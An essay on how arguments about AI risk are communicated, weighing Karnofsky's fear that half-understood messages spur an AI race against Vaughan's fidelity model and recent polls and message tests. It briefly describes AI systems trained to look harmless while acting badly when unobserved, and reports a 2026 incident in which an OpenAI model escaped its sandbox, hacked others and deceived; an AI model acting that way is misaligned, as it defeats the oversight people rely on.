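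Without the examples, nobody else can check whether those listeners misunderstood anything. A person can accept both claims and still want to race, perhaps because they think a careless rival will build the technology anyway and a careful builder should get there first. That is a disagreement about strategy, and a longer conversation might not change it. Someone would have to ask the people who are racing whether they think a careless builder endangers itself to distinguish a misunderstanding from a strategic disagreement.

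### How harmful is half a message?

Suppose such a message convinces 600 people that AI will be very powerful, but only 180 of them also accept that building it carelessly endangers everyone. The other 420 are partial believers. If the full believers each do one unit of good on average, they do 180 units in total. The message then does net harm if the partial believers each do more than 180 ÷ 420, or about 0.43, units of harm on average.

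The size of the audience makes no difference to that threshold. If q is the share of people who accept the second claim among those who accept the first, then:

break-even harm = q ÷ (1 − q)

With q at 30 per cent, as in this example, the message breaks even when each partial believer does 0.43 units of harm. The break-even figure rises to 1 when q is 50 per cent and 4 when it is 80 per cent, so a communicator who persuades most listeners of the second claim can still do good overall despite a few dangerous misunderstandings. A larger audience only multiplies the result. If partial believers each do 0.5 units of harm, the net loss is 30 units for every 1,000 listeners, or 30,000 units for a million.

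Most people who hear an argument about AI will do nothing, whichever parts they accept. If only 4 of the 420 partial believers act, each must do as much harm as 45 average full believers do good for the harm to offset the good. Someone who merely buys shares in a chip company probably wouldn't do that much harm, but an official with a large budget or the founder of an AI company could. The few full believers who act could also be very influential. So who hears the argument may matter more than how many do, which is presumably why Karnofsky worried about national security officials in particular.

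The calculation also counts every partial believer as a result of the message, although many would have heard about AI's power from someone else. Suppose that 300 of the 420 would soon have reached the same view by reading the news, while none of the 180 would have learned about the danger. The message then created only 120 partial believers, and each would have to do 1.5 units of harm to cancel out the good. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, a short guide for people considering such work, argues that outreach can no longer give most people their first impression of the subject, but can replace that impression with a better or worse one. For someone who already believes that AI will be powerful, hearing only the second claim is an improvement.

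### Fixing the danger people understood

Karnofsky had mixed feelings about spreading two kinds of message in isolation. One stresses how important and imminent powerful AI is, as in the friend's story. The other warns that AI is dangerous without explaining how, or mentions only the dangers that are easiest to understand. This warning can also encourage a race, since "dangerous" suggests "powerful", and it can make people feel safe too soon.

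Karnofsky imagined this happening in stages. AI systems cause some alarming incidents, which worry the public. Companies then train their systems not to misbehave, and incidents become rarer. People conclude that the problem is solved, but the training has taught the systems to look harmless and to cause trouble only when nobody would notice or when people could no longer stop them.

He compared this to professional cycling. When the sport was cracking down on drugs, Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean, but it later came out that he had just been very good at hiding his drug use. Even if a system really does behave well while people are in charge, nobody can safely test what it would do if it were in charge. King Lear faced the same problem when he had to guess how his daughters would treat him once he had given them his kingdom.

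Suppose a listener thinks the danger of AI is that chatbots give people false or offensive answers. Given this simplified idea of the danger, it is reasonable for that listener to relax when the answers improve. Another listener, who understands that training might teach a system to hide its faults, will look at the same test results and ask how the testers know this hasn't happened.

This part of the argument is hard to convey. In early 2023 Karnofsky thought that AI systems didn't yet do much that resembled deliberate deception, so he was asking people to worry about something they couldn't observe. The argument can also sound as if the speaker thinks of AI systems as people. Films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had familiarized people with the idea of machines turning on their makers, but had also made it sound like science fiction.

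Even if good behaviour can be a sign of deception, Karnofsky didn't say that no evidence could ever show that an AI system is safe. He wanted companies to demonstrate that their systems were safe before releasing them, and thought it would help a lot if they agreed in advance that certain kinds of evidence weren't good enough. But this message is even more detailed, and a listener who has only heard that AI is dangerous has no reason to ask for it.

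### A high standard instead of silence

Karnofsky called it "tempting" to give up on spreading messages, except to people who would certainly absorb the details, but thought communicators could do better. He did not think that efforts to raise awareness had already done more harm than good by attracting investment to AI, though he noted that someone could argue this. He thought that without those efforts, almost nobody would be aware of the major risks or working on them, which would be worse even if dangerous AI arrived later.

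He therefore wanted many more people to talk about AI risk, including journalists, novelists, TikTok creators, and anyone with friends or a Facebook account. But he set them the difficult goal of leaving their listeners able to hold a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth. Shouting that AI is the biggest deal ever doesn't achieve this. Neither does mildly saying that AI could harm society, because people can agree with that while learning almost nothing.

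Karnofsky recommended regular contact with people who already know or follow the communicator, rather than "viral blasts". This resembles Vaughan's ranking of channels, but Karnofsky made an exception for anyone skilled enough to put subtle ideas into a viral post. He was concerned with what the audience understands at the end, whereas Vaughan's components describe what a channel allows. For example, a dull two-hour lecture could do well on breadth and depth but fail Karnofsky's standard because the audience didn't understand it.

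He had tried to follow similar principles in his own series. He gave it a title about a century, which he thought would excite the readers he wanted more than the people he was most worried about. He discussed AI systems with harmful goals before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, because he expected hosts who approached him to treat the subject in more depth. He didn't claim to have got every trade-off right.

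When the essay appeared on the movement's forum, one reader complained that it depended on five or ten other posts, many of which linked to still more, and that it was unclear what message people were supposed to spread. Karnofsky replied that he had included short summaries of many of those posts for readers who didn't want to follow the links. Still, someone who can explain the argument accurately only by assigning a reading list will lose most of the audience.

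### The two arguments compared

Karnofsky's reasoning fits the five premises of Vaughan's argument fairly well, but the evidence and the feared results are different.

| Premise | Effective altruism | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ideas depend on one another | Without comparative advantage, career advice for a minority becomes advice for everyone | Without the danger of careless building, a case for caution becomes a case for racing |
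| 2. Channels differ in fidelity | Four components favour books, conferences and conversation | Regular contact usually works better, but skill can make up for a poor channel |
| 3. Low-fidelity channels alter the ideas | Headlines about earning to give | Cases that Karnofsky chose not to describe |
| 4. Altered versions are costly | The movement ends up smaller or diluted | People speed up AI development or stop worrying too early |
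| 5. Avoiding those channels reduces the cost | Doubtful, because journalists write anyway | Karnofsky rejects silence and asks for better messages |

The greatest difference is in premise 4. Vaughan worried that the movement would be weaker and do less good than it could have. Karnofsky feared that listeners would act in the wrong direction. The friend who joins the race would look like a success on Cotton-Barratt's chart of awareness and inclination, because they are interested, fairly well informed and keen to help.

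The contrast isn't absolute. A graduate who hears a careless account of replaceability may also act in the wrong direction by taking a harmful job, and someone who finds AI campaigners annoying may stop listening. But a misguided government could do more damage than one misguided graduate usually does, because it could change how quickly the whole world develops AI, even if its officials have never heard of effective altruism.

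Premise 1 is easier to challenge for AI risk than for effective altruism. A researcher who had discussed AI risk with Uber drivers, academics and strangers at social events since about 2017 found that ordinary people easily understood the argument that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. This version puts the danger first, and "us" includes whoever builds the machine, so a listener who remembers only that much has little reason to join a race to build it. If the researcher is right, partial uptake is partly due to the order in which people usually present the argument, and a short message could avoid it.

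The short version still doesn't explain why a well-behaved system might be dangerous, so it does less to prevent false reassurance. It also wouldn't satisfy people who care about accuracy for its own sake. One AI safety researcher guessed that outreach to the general public would do net harm, because in practice it would slow AI down only by creating a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs". On this view, a distorted message can be bad even when it leads people to want the right policy. They could abandon that policy as soon as someone showed them their reasons were wrong.

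Urgency also affects the two arguments differently. Effective altruists could wait a few years to explain themselves better and lose mainly the good that new members would have done in the meantime. If dangerous AI may arrive within those years, waiting could do much more harm. A shortage of time makes a bad first impression harder to correct, but it also leaves less time to reach people through books and retreats.

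### Did the fidelity model influence AI outreach?

The clearest documented link is the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2018 strategy, which cites Vaughan's post and prioritizes AI risk. Its list of dangers to the community includes people who don't share the community's aims and whose projects "could cause direct harm". This is close to Karnofsky's worry, but CEA applied the fidelity model to effective altruism's message and the training of its members. The strategy gives no advice about what to tell the public about AI.

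Karnofsky doesn't mention the model in his essay. He may well have known it, since people in the movement were widely referring to it a month earlier, but he explains his caution with the friend's story and his own experience. Someone who had watched people respond to AI risk by founding companies or seeking government contracts could have reached the same view without reading Vaughan.

In 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $60,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, praised the videos for being simple and accurate and for not sacrificing the quality of explanation to get more views. He also liked that Miles consulted researchers about which ideas needed better explanations. Habryka thought the main risk was that the field might grow too quickly, which could spread bad ideas, attract people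 without enough talent or background, and make coordination harder. He saw at least a 5 per cent chance that growth was harmful at that point, but recommended the grant anyway.

The fund belonged to EA Funds, which CEA then ran. CEA had also published the fidelity model, so Habryka could easily have got these ideas from there. But he doesn't cite the model, and a strict reading of it wouldn't suggest his decision, because he was paying for mass communication, though by someone he trusted to do it well. Miles's videos usually had more than 100,000 views, and Habryka wouldn't have been surprised if over 15 per cent of the people who discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through them.

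The outreach guide reports that people working on AI alignment had been very cautious about outreach, "possibly too much so", because they feared making a bad impression and attracting misdirected attention. It describes Miles's own rule that a video must be the best available on its topic, at least for some audience, while a podcast only has to be quite good and a talk can be less good still. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* advises beginners to start with small projects, get feedback from people they trust, and work up to larger projects.

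The guide's advice is much like Vaughan's on feedback and Todd's on first impressions. Its caution may come from CEA's writing, but it cites neither Vaughan nor Todd. On translation, it differs from Todd, who had urged the movement not to rush into Chinese. The guide suggests that AI safety materials in Chinese or Russian could have a significant impact.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025) included a score called "fidelity" in a formula for comparing AI safety videos. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, they tried to estimate how much useful viewing a donor gets per dollar. They multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message, and its alignment with what the donor wants to say. Fidelity combines how well a video conveys its message with how important the message is. An average Miles video has a fidelity score of 1, and if a donor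 would exchange ten minutes of another video for one minute of his, the other video scores 0.1.

Alignment can be negative in this formula (a video urging companies to accelerate AI as fast as possible might score −1), but fidelity can't. The formula can therefore count harm from a bad message, but not from a good message that viewers half understand. If an average audience watches 10,000 minutes of a cautious video with a fidelity of 0.1, the result is 1,000 useful minutes, even if those viewers then behave like Karnofsky's friend. To account for partial understanding, the formula would have to score the message people received instead of the one the creator sent.

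The scores are also personal judgements. One creator's YouTube channel received 0.2 for overall quality, while his or her own estimate was 2.7. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* kept the three scores but argued that they shouldn't be multiplied by minutes watched if donors want people to act. Abramovitch and Chen don't cite Vaughan, and "fidelity" is a common word that they could have chosen independently. They didn't think their results should cause large changes in funding.

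### Other reasons for keeping quiet

People who worried about AI had several reasons to stay silent that were unrelated to Vaughan's post, including embarrassment. A commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* had worked early on at a large technology company's AI lab, where raising the safety of very advanced AI was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting, and also rude because it implied that something was wrong with their work. People avoided it at lunch even though lunch with a colleague is the kind of long, personal conversation Vaughan recommended.

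Campaigners also feared looking ridiculous. According to *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, small protests would mostly ensure that people first heard of the danger from "those crazy fringe protestors", which would badly damage later attempts to persuade them. A commenter called this a strong conclusion with no evidence. The paper's argument, like Todd's, is about first impressions, but it concerns the messenger, who could seem like a crank even when handing out a detailed and accurate explanation.

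Politics was another concern. Habryka was glad that Miles presented AI safety as a set of technical problems and didn't divide researchers into good and bad. If one party adopts a cause, its opponents may reject it without considering the arguments, even if they have heard them accurately. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, thought that complicated arguments about losing control of AI wouldn't sustain a mass movement, which would have to draw on feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. This worry overlaps with Vaughan's fear of dilution, but here organisers change the message to attract allies, rather than to fit it into a short format. Others see such alliances as a strength. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the climate movement with uniting different groups, partly by connecting immediate harms such as traffic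 pollution to the long-term danger.

The fear of speeding up AI is the hardest to separate from concerns about fidelity, because Karnofsky's friend speeds it up through a misunderstanding. But an investor might understand everything, including the danger, and still put money into AI because they would keep the profits while everyone shared the risk. A longer, more careful explanation might only make that investor more confident about the technology. Improving the message doesn't help in such cases, so a communicator has to decide whether the good done by people who respond well outweighs the harm done by those who don't.

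## What public campaigns on AI risk show about the model

In January 2023 Karnofsky could only guess how a mass audience would respond to arguments about AI risk. Campaigners have since tried statements, books, protests, podcasts and short videos, and in September 2026 resignations from AI companies drew another burst of attention. Millions of people have now heard some version of the argument, but most only briefly, which is risky according to the fidelity model.

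Combined with Karnofsky's idea of partial uptake, the model implies two predictions about AI, though Vaughan made none. The first is that brief messages will leave people worried but unable to explain why. The second is that these messages will make some people keen to race to build AI, because they accept that it will be powerful but miss the danger. A fair test would give some people a short message and others a long one, ask both groups to explain the argument, and ask again months later.

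### What the message tests measured

People's concern about AI risk is easy to raise, at least for a few minutes. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Twenty were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Reading the text and answering two questions took them three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81 per cent said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

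Wilson had no control group, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned". The other two were "less concerned" and "no change", so if everyone had answered at random, 60 per cent would have reported more concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a better design, in which AI experts read one of four passages assigned at random. One was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction, which provided a baseline for the others.

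Wilson didn't ask anyone to explain what they had read, but judging by the scores, understanding may not have mattered much. One text explained why an AI system that takes its goals literally might cause harm, while another mainly reported that experts were worried. The second raised concern slightly more, by 1.52 points compared with 1.24 on a scale that went up to 3, and took about half as long to read. But the differences between the four texts weren't statistically significant.

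*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test, led by the Seismic Foundation, of which messages people find most compelling. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

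This method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether all 18 would have led people to sign a petition, or none. The researchers wanted to know what makes people act, but they recorded only which messages people picked. Their focus groups suggest that the messages people pick may not be the ones that make them act, since participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health as a whole.

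Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These reasons have little to do with fidelity. If they are right, more nuance may not help much, because even a three-hour podcast about extinction would still remind listeners of death.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a live discussion, a much richer channel. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing him out and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey questions before and after. Their average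 estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. The first group also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned in an hour what the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot weaknesses in the argument. A few questions about the argument's content would have helped to separate these explanations. Without them, nobody knows whether people learn more from an hour at Harvard than from Wilson's three minutes, as the fidelity model would suggest.

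Neither Wilson nor Kestin and Soares checked months later whether their effects had lasted. Research on other topics suggests that much of the effect would have faded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that when researchers contacted people again, only 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Wilson's readers became 1.5 points more concerned on average. If they kept the same share of that increase, they would end up about 0.2 points more concerned than they began. The persuaders in the 2026 study used conversation, which Vaughan ranked near the top, so fading isn't limited to short messages.

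### A real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a speech as they heard it. In the first round, the speech used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August 2026, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script worked with both liberal and conservative men and women.

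Focus groups are too small to give reliable percentages, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. But the incident eased one of Karnofsky's difficulties, which was that people couldn't yet observe the deception he warned about. By 2026 a communicator could describe an example in a few sentences. The added evidence made the same short format a more accurate way to explain the danger. A fixed ranking of channels can't reflect that change.

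Participants in the second round also brought up *2001*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. This isn't surprising, since the script had mentioned Hollywood, but some of them may have remembered the fiction better than the incident afterward.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious asked about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign meant only to pass such laws could therefore talk about jobs and children without explaining how people might lose control of AI. But voters recruited that way could easily feel safe too soon, as Karnofsky feared.

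### Do worried people want to race?

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026. Sixty-three per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the same respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the United States might fall behind.

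These figures can't establish partial uptake, although they look like it. Partial uptake means one person holds a certain combination of beliefs, and the totals don't show who gave which answers. If 63 per cent see a serious risk and 31 per cent want to carry on, the share who do both could be from zero to 31 per cent. Besides, someone who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity has accepted the claim that Karnofsky's friend missed.

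Many people evidently want both safety and a lead over China in AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes another September poll, in which about 80 per cent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. If that figure was 45 per cent, at least 25 per cent of adults must have given both answers (80 + 45 − 100).

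People can consistently want both strict AI rules and a lead over China, and most seem to know which they want more. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead to China. A year earlier, most voters in a survey by the same company had wanted to keep that lead.

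Mentioning China does change some people's answers. America's New Majority Project asked voters the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, though half still wanted limits. People can worry about China without having heard an argument about AI risk, so some support for racing would exist even if Karnofsky and everyone like him had said nothing about that risk.

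Some people also stand to gain from spreading that worry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies strategically use the idea of an arms race to argue against regulation. For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation".

The preference for caution also predates September's news. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) puts support for more regulation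 at 66 per cent in October 2026, six points higher than ten months before. September's news may have contributed to that rise, but most people already held the view. Some may hold it for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as distrust of large technology companies, which *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found in both parties.

These polls don't show large numbers of people becoming racers, as they should if years of brief messages had had that effect. The best evidence on the other side is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of its military use, but those people were more supportive.

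That could be partial uptake, depending on which danger people have in mind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but according to its commentary, people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Wanting a powerful weapon makes sense if the danger is an enemy who has one, but owning it is no protection if the danger is that nobody can control it. Misuse by enemies is also easier to explain in a sentence. A message that covers only misuse could lead people towards a race even though everything in it is true, and asking people only whether AI is "risky" would not reveal this.

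### Guardrails on one condition

Karnofsky was more worried about officials than about the public. Ortutay and Sanders write that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. Karnofsky's friend reached the same position, but by missing half the argument. Trump has heard the warnings about extinction and dismissed them, according to The Express Tribune, so a fuller version of the argument might not have changed his mind.

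Other politicians, in both parties, are looking for safeguards that would keep the United States competitive with China. A leader who accepts guardrails only if the country keeps its lead may have misunderstood the danger or may have thought hard about it. Two questions would help to tell which:

| What the leader believes | Slow down alone? | Slow down if China does too? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful, and careless building isn't a serious danger | No | No |
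| Careless building endangers everyone, but China will race regardless | No | Yes |
| Careless building endangers everyone, and racing makes it worse | Yes | Yes |

If leaders are asked only whether they would slow down alone, one who sees no danger may give the same answer as one who sees it but expects a rival to race. Engagious came close to asking about both slowing down alone and slowing down together. Some conservative men in its groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which suggests that they wanted restraint and doubted only that it would be mutual. A "no" to both questions would be harder to interpret, because a leader might accept the danger and still expect China to cheat on an agreement.

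The best-known case of a warning that encouraged the AI race is a long book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits it with partly motivating the founding of OpenAI. A book of that length has room to explain the danger of AI, so lack of space doesn't explain why someone would read it all and then start an AI company.

### Should the message be simpler?

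The 2026 Transformer article argues that people working on AI safety deliberately excluded the public, partly for fear of starting a race. Lobbyists, populists and a few violent individuals then filled the gap. A San Francisco protest against the AI race that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The article recommends starting with what people already worry about. Its example is an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about AI at work and the data centre being built behind the local school, and his teenager spends hours on ChatGPT. A campaigner could start with those concerns, then move on to unaccountable companies and finally to unaccountable machines.

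Engagious found that this order worked, with one addition. Present-day worries didn't make catastrophe seem plausible until the script included the Hugging Face incident.

Others would simplify much further. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had received nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words, and thought the field was losing the public to people with worse arguments but better slogans. The commenter wanted short, frightening messages now and caveats once people were paying attention. The commenter's example was "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", which they thought had been gaining attention until other people in the field added too many qualifications.

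That slogan is a better message than Vaughan's ranking suggests. It rules out the idea that the right country or company could build the technology safely, which is the point Karnofsky's friend missed. But it doesn't convey how uncertain the claim is. In a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 per cent, though the question didn't assume that anyone would build superintelligence. People who hear the slogan first and the 5 per cent later may feel tricked. And if people drop qualifications when they retell information, as Graeber and colleagues found, many of those who hear the slogan will never hear the caveats.

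In the Transformer article, Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, argues for accuracy because he fears that a badly run movement could ruin the field's main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Careless language has already led the Center for AI Safety to part with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the wording.

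Leicht also thinks coalitions distort priorities. Two members of Congress drafted a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI. The draft would also have overridden many other state laws, and prominent safety groups forcefully rejected it. Leicht thought there were reasonable objections but that the gains in safety would "unmistakably be real". If he is right, these groups understood the draft but rejected those gains because of their politics, and a more accurate message to the public wouldn't have prevented that.

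Both sides appeal to the history of the climate movement. Erik Hoel, quoted in another Transformer article, summed up what had worked for climate activists as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". *Notes from the other existential risk* describes years spent producing better graphs and scripts for rebutting deniers, in the hope that people who knew the facts would pressure their governments. The essay calls this a mistake but is just as critical of relying on fear.

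Some campaigners avoid the choice by talking to fewer people. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, so someone should tell them plainly. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* agrees that awareness is low but adds that most people who shape and enforce AI policy don't believe the problem exists. Someone new to the argument may need only a clear explanation, but someone who disbelieves it needs evidence. Either way, a long private meeting with an official is the kind of channel Vaughan recommended.

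Someone who works in climate communications has proposed, as a compromise, an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British charity that groups the public by values, finds out what motivates each group and whom it trusts, and publishes the results as a free toolkit. The new organization would test messages about AI and train doctors, scientists and religious leaders to use the ones that worked. The proposer expected modest effects, and one commenter doubted that public engagement was what AI safety lacked most.

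Such a body could also run the missing test of the fidelity model, if it measured more than appeal. It could randomly assign people to a slogan, a short article or an hour's discussion. Months later, it could ask them to explain why a well-behaved AI system might still be dangerous, and then ask both questions about China. Suppose 15 per cent of the slogan group, but only 10 per cent of the discussion group, believed in AI's power, missed its danger and wanted to race. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The three groups would total about 2,100 people, roughly as many as answered Politico's poll.
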